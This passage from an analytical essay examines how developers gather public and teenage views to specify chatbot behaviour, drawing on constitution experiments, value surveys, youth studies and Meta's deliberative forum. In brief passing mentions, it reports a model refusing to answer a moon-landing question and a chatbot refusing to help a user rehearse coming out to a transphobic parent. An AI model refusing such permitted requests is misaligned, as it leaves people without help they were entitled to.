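Staff put each principle in the form "Choose the response that..." and used the list to train a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which AI judgements based on written principles guide the training. For comparison, they trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own constitution of the time, which had 58 principles. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

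The two models performed almost identically on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The raters judged the model trained on Anthropic's list to be more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, which was only just significant. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's list showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Since the researchers trained only one model on each list, they could not tell which principles caused these differences, or whether a second pair of models would differ in the same way.

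When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on survey questions about politics, the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. Huang and colleagues trace both tendencies to the public's emphasis on objectivity. People who voted for a principle of objectivity may have wanted only one of these results, and the votes can't show which.

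The researchers also didn't directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. OpenAI later tested how closely its own models follow individual clauses of its Model Spec. Without such a test, a developer can't tell whether a principle is too vague to matter or the training didn't work.

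### One word, several demands

People who want an AI to be truthful can mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed statements by 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. The statements came from the PRISM dataset, were written in English and averaged about 40 words. Nearly half of the people (49%) asked for truthfulness, and less than a quarter asked for any other single value.

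But those who explained what they meant by "truthful" wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to cite reliable sources or follow the consensus of experts. Others wanted every side of a question so they could make up their own minds, and a few wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. Suppose a user asks whether a herbal remedy works for depression, and most experts think it doesn't. The first group wants to hear that, the second also wants to hear the case from people who believe it works, and the third may suspect that the experts are hiding something. People in all three groups could rate "the chatbot should be truthful" 7 out of 7.

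On other subjects people simply disagreed. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 131 were in favour, 76 against and 22 mixed or unclear. If a developer scored these as 1, −1 and 0, the average would be 0.24, which looks like mild approval even though few people held that view. Some wanted warmth and emotional support, and others found a humanlike chatbot creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships.

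A default that users can change would satisfy many participants. They often suggested this themselves; one asked that an AI never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Participants can't express such a condition by ranking two replies. A changeable default helps less with safety restrictions, because the people who want them are often worried about what other users might do, and those users could switch the restrictions off. One participant who disliked restrictions, however, described a chatbot refusing to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

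The percentages need some care because two researchers who independently classified a sample of the statements agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The statements also leave out things people cared about but didn't think to mention. Only 2% asked for privacy, but when Meta's forum raised the subject directly, opposition to the secret use of past conversations was widespread even before deliberation. A developer who ranked values by how often people mentioned them would put privacy far below politeness.

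### From reasons to principles

When a rater's choice could have several explanations, a developer can ask the rater to explain it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the model says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it says it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The rater preferred the longer reply.

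The person who chose the longer reply wrote that the shorter one came across as "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive. This reason supports a rule about tone, which would apply to replies of any length. Someone who saw only the choice might infer instead that chatbots should give more detail.

In a method built by Bell and colleagues, a language model rewrites each such reason as a general principle, and software groups similar principles. The model then summarises each group, and the method keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. People's reasons for preferring one reply to another rarely mention serious dangers, which seldom come up in ordinary conversations, or the many kinds of bad behaviour that models already avoid. The researchers therefore added principles drawn from the general statements in PRISM.

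In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution, both for themselves and for widespread use, to one that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone. They also found it more coherent and more pluralistic. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally on standard tests, though the model whose constitution drew on people's reasons emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.

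This is good evidence that people like the text better, but a text can be more appealing without being more faithful to what people meant. The rewriting can also change a statement's scope. One participant wanted an AI that would remember past conversations "and learn from them what I like and don't like". The model turned this personal wish into a general principle that AI should remember past conversations and learn user preferences. The principle also omits whether users know about the memory and can delete it, which mattered a great deal to participants in Meta's forum when they discussed memory.

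A developer could reduce this risk by showing each person the principle drawn from their words and asking whether they would want it applied to everyone. This adds one question, and people who say no could explain what the principle is missing.

### The case next door

Survey respondents can agree on a case without settling the rule behind it, just as the jurors agreed for different reasons that somebody must be told about the girl who fainted. Suppose 72% of respondents to a survey want a parent to hear about the girl, whose home seems safe, and 81% do not want a parent to hear about the boy who says he is gay and is afraid of his father. Suppose also that both majorities are stable.

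Two rules that fit the ratings are to tell a parent when a child is in physical danger, and to tell a parent unless home may be unsafe. They give the same answer in both surveyed cases, but they conflict when a child is in physical danger and home may be unsafe, or when neither is true. The survey didn't ask about those two cases.

| | Home seems safe | Home may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical danger** | The girl who fainted: both rules tell a parent | Danger rule tells, home rule does not |
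| **No physical danger** | Danger rule does not tell, home rule tells | The boy who is afraid: both rules keep quiet |

A larger sample or more precise scores would not help, because nobody rated the two cases in the other cells. In those cases, a model's behaviour would depend on which rule it happened to learn in training.

Here the developer can fill the gap with two more survey items, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features, such as the child's age group, whether the danger is immediate and whether another adult already knows, produce 1,024 combinations for this one question. CoVal has only 986 prompts across all its subjects, which range from beef to adoption law.

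Written reasons narrow the choice, but some people who mentioned the girl's health might still object to telling a violent father, and would realise this only when they saw the case. Huang and colleagues raise a similar difficulty, that people can agree on a principle in general but disagree about how to apply it.

A more efficient approach is to write down the rules that fit the scores, look for cases where those rules call for different replies, and ask about those cases. The developer could show the same respondents a scenario in which a girl has fainted and is afraid of her father, with the replies that two competing rules would produce. If the respondents reject both replies, the developer needs a third rule, perhaps one that has the chatbot contact an adult outside the home.

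## What young people's survey answers can stand for

Several large surveys of young people and AI came out in 2026. They mostly ask what young people do with chatbots and how they feel about them, and hardly ever how a chatbot should behave. They would be little help to a developer who wants to know, for example, what teenagers think a chatbot should do about a girl who has fainted and is afraid of her father.

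### What the large surveys measure

In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Of the teenagers, 64% used chatbots, 54% had used them for schoolwork, and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. When asked how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, 36% expected the effect to be good and 15% expected it to be bad.

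For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues at Boston Children's Hospital's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users of the same ages in the United States, Brazil and France. In Brazil, 46% of these users used chatbots daily, compared with 36% in the United States and 20% in France.

The same lab worked with the polling company Gallup on the largest of these studies, which covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether one caused the other.

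The questions in such surveys measure at least four different things. The examples in this table paraphrase items from the three-country survey.

| What the question measures | Example | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How often do you ask chatbots for advice about mental health? | Which conversations a specification has to cover |
| Worry | How concerned are you about the way AI collects your personal information? | Which subjects need questions of their own |
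| Views on what people should do | How appropriate is it to use a chatbot as a therapist? | Where teenagers would draw lines for users |
| Wishes about the chatbot | Do you want the chatbot to show you more affection? | What one user would like for themselves |

The questionnaire appended to the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) has 93 numbered questions. Only three come close to asking how a chatbot should behave.

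One of these asks teenagers whether they want the chatbot to show them more affection. A lonely 14-year-old might strongly agree and still think chatbots shouldn't be affectionate with 14-year-olds. Another asks how important it is, when deciding whether to use an AI companion, that "your conversations are private", without saying from whom. A teenager might be thinking of the company, classmates or parents, but only privacy from parents matters in the case of the girl who fainted. The remaining question asks how appropriate it is to, for example, use a chatbot as a therapist. Someone who answers "very inappropriate" hasn't told the developer whether the chatbot should refuse, carry on, or suggest a counsellor.

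Pew asked parents whether they would be okay with their teenager using chatbots for eight purposes. This is the only question about permission in the results Pew has published. For emotional support or advice, 18% said yes, 58% said no and 20% weren't sure. A developer could use these figures to choose the default for a parental control. But in the published questions, Pew asked teenagers whether they had used a chatbot for emotional support, not whether a chatbot should give it. Pew hasn't published all of its questions, so it may have asked teenagers something closer to that.

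Teenagers' answers also differed widely between countries. Among the chatbot users, 84% of Brazilians said AI helps them realise their creative vision, compared with 47% of Americans and 48% of the French. The average of the three, 60%, is not close to any country's figure. In Gallup's study, almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles who had one. Within the United States, boys were more likely than girls to say that a chatbot can serve as a friend (46% against 33%). A developer who reports what young people want therefore has to specify which young people it means.

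### Rules that adults draw from the answers

The Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* pairs each finding with a suggested design for companies, and several of the suggestions are specific enough for a behaviour specification. One is to make a "learning mode" the default for schoolwork, so that the chatbot works through the reasoning instead of handing over the answer. Another is that, on personal matters, a chatbot should say "here are some options" instead of "here's what I'd recommend", to avoid sounding like an adviser.

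The teenagers did not ask for either of these rules. At least two-thirds of them said a chatbot they often used was warm, and 59% of those in the United States and Brazil said its advice had helped them make a more informed decision. The lab objects to phrases like "here's what I'd recommend" because they imply judgement and clinical insight that a chatbot lacks, and can encourage teenagers to treat its replies as expert guidance.

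The survey shows only that teenagers find chatbots warm and helpful. The rule also depends on a judgement by the lab's staff about what is good for teenagers. That judgement may well be right, since the lab's researchers know more about adolescent health than a 15-year-old does, and people often like things that are bad for them. But a company that adopted the rule could say only that it had followed expert advice based on a survey of teenagers, not that teenagers wanted the rule.

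Testing the wording on teenagers would be cheap. A survey could describe a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot whether to break up with her boyfriend. Half the respondents would see a reply that recommends something, and the other half would see one that lists options. The survey could then ask how suitable the reply is for someone her age and whether it sounds like expert advice, which is the danger the lab has in mind.

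### Asking about particular situations

In a study with 38 people, researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands came closer to asking what a chatbot should do (Guan, Goeschl and colleagues, *Operationalizing Governance for Youth-Facing LLM Well-being Support*, 2026). They first drafted several fictional young people, using an international mental health survey and posts from a Dutch online forum. In three 90-minute workshops, 24 young people with an average age of 17.6 criticised these characters and rewrote their worries, routines, friends and online habits to make them more realistic. This produced seven characters.

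The researchers then interviewed 14 other people (young people, parents and youth care workers) for half an hour each about how a chatbot should treat the characters. Their questions included what else the system would need to know about a character "to respond safely" and what could go wrong. Talking about a fictional character let people discuss painful subjects without revealing anything about themselves.

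Three researchers coded the interviews separately, using the participants' own words as labels, and grouped the labels into 11 themes. The table gives the themes in simpler language.

| Area | What participants wanted a chatbot to do | Did the groups agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Ask questions that clarify and prompt reflection; support young people's autonomy; make clear that it isn't human; protect privacy; stay neutral | Broadly yes |
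| Context | Match the user's reading level; personalise without stereotyping; keep up with changes in the user's life | Broadly yes |
| Escalation | Limit the subjects it covers and the authority it claims; help the user connect with other people; find relevant stories from peers | No |

Escalation means moving from the chatbot to outside help, the same problem as in the case of the girl who fainted. The young people proposed a step in between, in which the chatbot would use personal information to refer someone to peers. Respondents could not have given this answer, or the invented jury's, to a survey item that offered only "tell her parents" and "keep it secret."

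Guan and colleagues turned the themes into preliminary requirements, with sample dialogues that a developer could use for training or testing. They call the study formative, and its small size is a good reason to treat it that way. It had fourteen interviews across three groups, an average of fewer than five per group, so the evidence of disagreement about escalation comes from only a few conversations. The study also excluded clinical cases, which would probably include a girl who has hardly eaten for three weeks.

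The choice of participants is a strength, however, because probably few of them would have volunteered for a weekend of discussion about AI. Both groups came through organisations that work with young people from poorer backgrounds, and those in the workshops were at risk of dropping out of vocational training. The study can't show how many young people hold a view, but it can supply answer options and missing details for a survey that measures this.

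Another project gave adults realistic scenarios about teenagers. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes the iRAISE Lab, a two-day workshop where people from industry and experts on children examined how a model's replies can shift from those of a tool to something more like a relationship. The wider project consulted young people about which design choices matter, and a group called Youth Voices joined a later discussion in Paris with governments and companies. But the workshop's judgements came from adult professionals, so a developer should not present them as teenagers' scores.

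The project is still useful for deciding what to ask. AI companies told the organisers which decisions they found hardest, including how human a chatbot should seem, how often it should remind users that it isn't a person, whether to limit conversation length, and what to do when someone mentions suicide. A survey writer could turn each decision into several scenarios for teenagers to judge.

### Students deliberate about AI at school

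Young people can also deliberate. In October 2023, high-school researchers at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online deliberative poll on AI in American high schools (amyzqtang, 2025, *A Nationwide Deliberation on the Use of AI in High Schools*). Students discussed 14 proposals on Stanford's platform and rated them from 0 to 10.

The most popular proposal was that schools should give students guidelines and resources for using AI responsibly. Students preferred a warning or a lower grade as the penalty for breaking a school's AI policy, and generally opposed suspension and expulsion. They also worried that software for detecting AI-written work makes mistakes. These views are sensible, and a group of adults might not have done better.

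The poll is weak evidence of what American students think. About half the participants came from a national panel of young people, and the student organisers recruited the rest through their own schools and contacts. The incentives included service hours, a certificate and advice about college, which would appeal most to ambitious students. Only 71 of the 115 participants completed both questionnaires. Even a random sample of 71 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and these 71 were the most conscientious members of a group of volunteers.

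The account lists the most popular proposals but includes no scores from before or after the discussion and no mention of a control group, so it can't show whether deliberation changed what the students thought. The way results were reported could also exaggerate small changes. The organisers counted 6 as moderate support and 7 to 10 as strong support, so a student who moved from 6 to 7 would have become a strong supporter.

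The subject also differed, because the students discussed rules for pupils and teachers, such as when someone may use AI for homework. A chatbot's developer would need to know whether the chatbot should write an essay for a student whose school forbids using AI for it. Someone who wants lenient punishments for students who break that rule may still want the chatbot to refuse.

### Young adults compared with everyone else

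Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots offers a better test of whether young people can stand in for the public, because adults of all ages rated the same proposals before and after deliberating. Its youngest group was aged 18 to 24, so it provides no direct evidence about 15-year-olds. But we can compare young adults' first answers with their own later answers and with older people's answers.

The result differed from country to country.

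| Country | Proposal | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations without telling the user | People aged 18 to 24 were keener than everyone older | They opposed it as much as people aged 55 and over |
| Germany | Make chatbots humanlike | Young adults were closer to older people | The gap widened, largely because young adults grew keener |
| Spain | Let people use chatbots for romance or any lawful purpose | No significant gap by age | A gap opened as young adults lost enthusiasm and older people gained it |
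| United States | Let people use chatbots for romance or any lawful purpose | People under 45 were far keener than older people | The gap remained, though age gaps generally shrank a little |

In Brazil, the most striking case, young adults' support for secret memory dropped by about 30 percentage points. A developer who had surveyed only young Brazilians, and only once, would have badly misjudged the public, as well as the views those same young people held a few days later.

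In the United States, discussion narrowed the age gap much less. On romance, other lawful uses and help with human relationships, support before deliberation was about 20 to 40 points higher among people under 45 than among older people, who made up about half the participants. A survey of the younger half alone would therefore have overstated the whole sample's support by roughly 10 to 20 points. Some of the age gap remained after deliberation, so more discussion among young people would not have removed it.

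The groups aged 18 to 24 were small, with roughly 50 Brazilians, 40 Americans, 30 Spaniards and 30 Germans. A net fall of 30 points among 50 people means about 15 changed sides, which is hard to attribute to chance. The German and Spanish results are less reliable, since a percentage based on 30 people can easily be off by 18 points. With dozens of proposals and several age groups to compare, some gaps would also appear or disappear by chance.

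Age may not be the cause of the gaps. Americans who had already used a chatbot were about 20 points more supportive of humanlike chatbots than those who hadn't, and 20 to 30 points more supportive of letting people use them as they like. If young adults had used chatbots more, part of the age gap would reflect chatbot use rather than age, and might fade as older people took up chatbots. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to compare young and old people who use chatbots equally often.

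It also matters whom the young adults talked to. Deliberative polls normally assign people to groups at random. Between 7% and 16% of participants were aged 18 to 24, so in groups of ten, many of them would have had nobody else their age. Young Brazilians may have turned against secret memory because they heard good arguments, or because everyone else in the group was older and disliked it. Fifty teenagers who discussed the question among themselves might have reached a different conclusion.

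#### Two gaps that can cancel out

The forum shows why a developer needs three figures to judge a survey of young people. The difference between their scores and the judgement of a deliberating public is the sum of two gaps:

(young people before − young people after) + (young people after − the public after)

The left-hand bracket is the effect of using a score instead of a considered judgement, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of including only young people instead of everyone.

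In the invented deliberative poll, 29% of the public agreed after the weekend that the chatbot should keep the secret of the girl who fainted. If a survey of teenagers found 60% in favour, the gap would be 31 points. If those teenagers then deliberated and finished at 45%, the lack of discussion would account for 15 points of the gap and age for the other 16, and the developer would have to correct for both.

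A match between a youth survey and an adult deliberation on one item, or even on several, is weak evidence that the survey measures the same thing. Suppose the teenagers' survey had found 29%, exactly matching the public, but the teenagers would have moved up to 44% after discussing the case. The two gaps would then be −15 and +15 points and would cancel out. On the next question they might add up instead.

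No published study appears to have collected all three figures for scenarios about chatbot behaviour. Meta's forum comes closest, but it used general proposals and included no one under 18. A proper test would give the same scenarios to teenagers and to a cross-section of adults, have a random half of each group deliberate, and then ask everyone again.

### Which teenagers end up in the sample

Most surveys of minors need a parent's cooperation, which can greatly affect who takes part. Pew asked parents from a research company's randomly selected panel for permission to contact one of their children. Of 2,067 eligible households, 449 parents (22%) did not consent. About 90% of the teenagers whose parents agreed finished the survey, so parents' decisions removed nearly three times as many teenagers as the teenagers' own did.

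This may be harmless on most subjects, but it is more worrying when the question is what a chatbot should tell parents. A father who wants to know everything his son says may be less willing to let a stranger question him in private. Suppose half of the teenagers in a sample favour secrecy, but 80% of those whose parents refused would have favoured it. Including them would raise the share in favour to about 57%. Pew adjusts its results for things like age, sex, region and household income, but none of these measures how safe a teenager feels at home.

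The survey also represents only teenagers who live with their parents. It leaves out a boy whose father has thrown him out for being gay, though he may know better than anyone what a chatbot's disclosure could lead to.

The Digital Wellness Lab instead recruited people who had signed up with survey companies, which paid them for taking part. In the introduction to the American survey, the lab promised anonymity, encouraged respondents to tell a parent, and had them agree to take part by pressing "next". This approach may reach some teenagers whose parents would refuse Pew. But people who join survey panels for money are not a random sample, and the lab accepted only those who had used a chatbot. In Pew's survey, 36% of American teenagers had not used chatbots or had not heard of them, and they might also have views on whether a classmate's chatbot should raise the alarm.

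Random samples lose people too. Only 8% of those the panel company first approached agreed to join, many later left, and some ignored the invitation to this survey. The combined response rate was 1.2%. Pew's sample is still better for estimating percentages, because people couldn't volunteer for it, but its margin of error of 3.3 points covers only chance differences in who was selected.

Google sponsored the three-country survey, and the lab's lead researcher has done paid consulting for the company. The lab told participants this at the start. Nothing in the questions obviously favours Google, but outsiders have reason to read them carefully because the company makes a chatbot.

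### How teenagers answer rating scales

The lab told teenagers that its survey would take 15 to 20 minutes. Someone who saw all 93 questions would have had an average of at most 13 seconds for each, and many of them are grids with several lines. That is enough time to report how often you use a chatbot for homework, but not to read about a girl who has fainted, imagine her parents, and decide what a chatbot should do for her. A developer who wanted to add scenarios to such a survey would have to drop most of the other questions.

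Anyone who failed one of the lab's attention checks lost their payment, but passing them doesn't show that someone has thought about the other questions.

Small mistakes in the order of a scale's answers can also distort the scores. In the published questionnaire, the seven-point scale for the statement about affection puts "agree" before "somewhat agree". If teenagers saw the answers in that order, an analyst who numbered the boxes from 1 to 7 would score "somewhat agree" as stronger agreement than "agree".

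Pew's results suggest how often teenagers have no firm view. When Pew asked whether AI would do certain jobs better or worse than people, between 16% and 25% chose "not sure", with the highest share on medical diagnosis. The lab's question about using chatbots as therapists offered only four answers, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". Unsure teenagers could skip the question, but if they answered, they had to call this use either appropriate or inappropriate.

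None of this shows that teenagers use rating scales worse than adults. Adults also click carelessly and contradict themselves, and in the British retest of moral dilemmas they reversed 14% of their judgements within about a week. To compare teenagers with adults, a researcher would have to give both groups the same scenarios twice. If 20% of teenagers and 14% of adults reversed their judgement of a scenario, the study would need a little over 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using several scenarios would reduce that number. The lab's survey can't be used in this comparison because it was fully anonymous.

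### How settled a teenager's views are

Even a teenager who answers carefully may think differently in a year. Neugnot-Cerioli describes adolescence as a period when people turn from their parents toward their friends, work out who they are, and are still developing the way they learn from feedback. Research on the brain gives some reason to expect teenagers' opinions about chatbots to change, though it doesn't show how long those opinions last.

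Opinions about AI are already changing. Bickham and colleagues report that fewer American teenagers call chatbots "creepy" than two years earlier. Different teenagers answered each time, so the fall may come from growing familiarity, better chatbots, or a new group of 13-year-olds who have never known a time without chatbots. Whatever the cause, a rule based on the earlier figure would now be out of date.

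Participants in the Dutch study wanted a chatbot to keep up with changes in a young person's life instead of using old information. A developer who keeps relying on last year's scores makes the same mistake.

Neugnot-Cerioli also summarises research showing that adolescents can reason well in neutral settings but are more likely to take risks when friends, strong emotions or immediate rewards are involved. This could count in favour of an anonymous survey, since a 15-year-old who judges a scenario alone may reason better than one who has to argue in front of classmates. Organisers of a youth jury should take particular care to let members give their final answers privately, and should not assume that more discussion always improves judgement.

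But the girl who fainted would be frightened and possibly ashamed, and might want something quite different from what calm teenagers in a neutral setting recommend for her. Their recommendations are still worth considering, since people often make good rules in advance for moments when they expect to think badly. A survey should therefore ask separately what respondents would want for themselves in that state and what they think the rule should be.

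The same distinction helps with another objection, that teenagers may prefer a chatbot that is bad for them. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that disagreement, embarrassment and rejection help adolescents learn to get on with other people, and that a chatbot which always agrees removes some of this practice. Teenagers asked to choose the reply they like best may choose the agreeable one every time. Adults like flattery too, so this can't justify ignoring only the young. A developer could ask teenagers which reply they would enjoy more and which they would want a younger sibling to receive, and see how often the answers differ.

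### Why ask young people at all

A developer can have good reasons to ask teenagers without believing that they speak for everyone. Teenagers are heavy users of chatbots, and some use them for very personal things. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. Most teenagers are too young to vote, so they have less influence than adults over the laws that govern these systems.

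Parents can't reliably answer for young people. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did, and more than a quarter of parents weren't sure. Parents also have their own interest in whether a chatbot keeps secrets from them. That is a good reason to ask both groups and report their answers separately.

Young people will also live with AI for longer than anyone else, which is a better reason to survey them again than to treat their current answers as a forecast. Someone who is 15 in 2026 will be 30 in 2041, and may then be deciding what a chatbot should tell her about her child. She will probably have changed her views if they came from being young, but if they came from growing up with chatbots, she may keep them, and the next generation of parents will think as she does. Distinguishing between these explanations requires surveys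 that follow the same people as they age.

Teenagers can also correct the scenarios before anyone gives a score. The young people in the Dutch workshops rewrote characters that adults had drafted, and a developer could ask a similar group to check survey items. The item about the girl who fainted, for example, doesn't say whether anyone else knows. The group might say that she would have told a friend before she told a chatbot. In the three-country survey, more than half of the teenagers who asked a chatbot for personal advice had also asked a parent or a peer about the same subject. Respondents who assume that a friend is already helping the girl may answer differently from those who think she has told only the chatbot.
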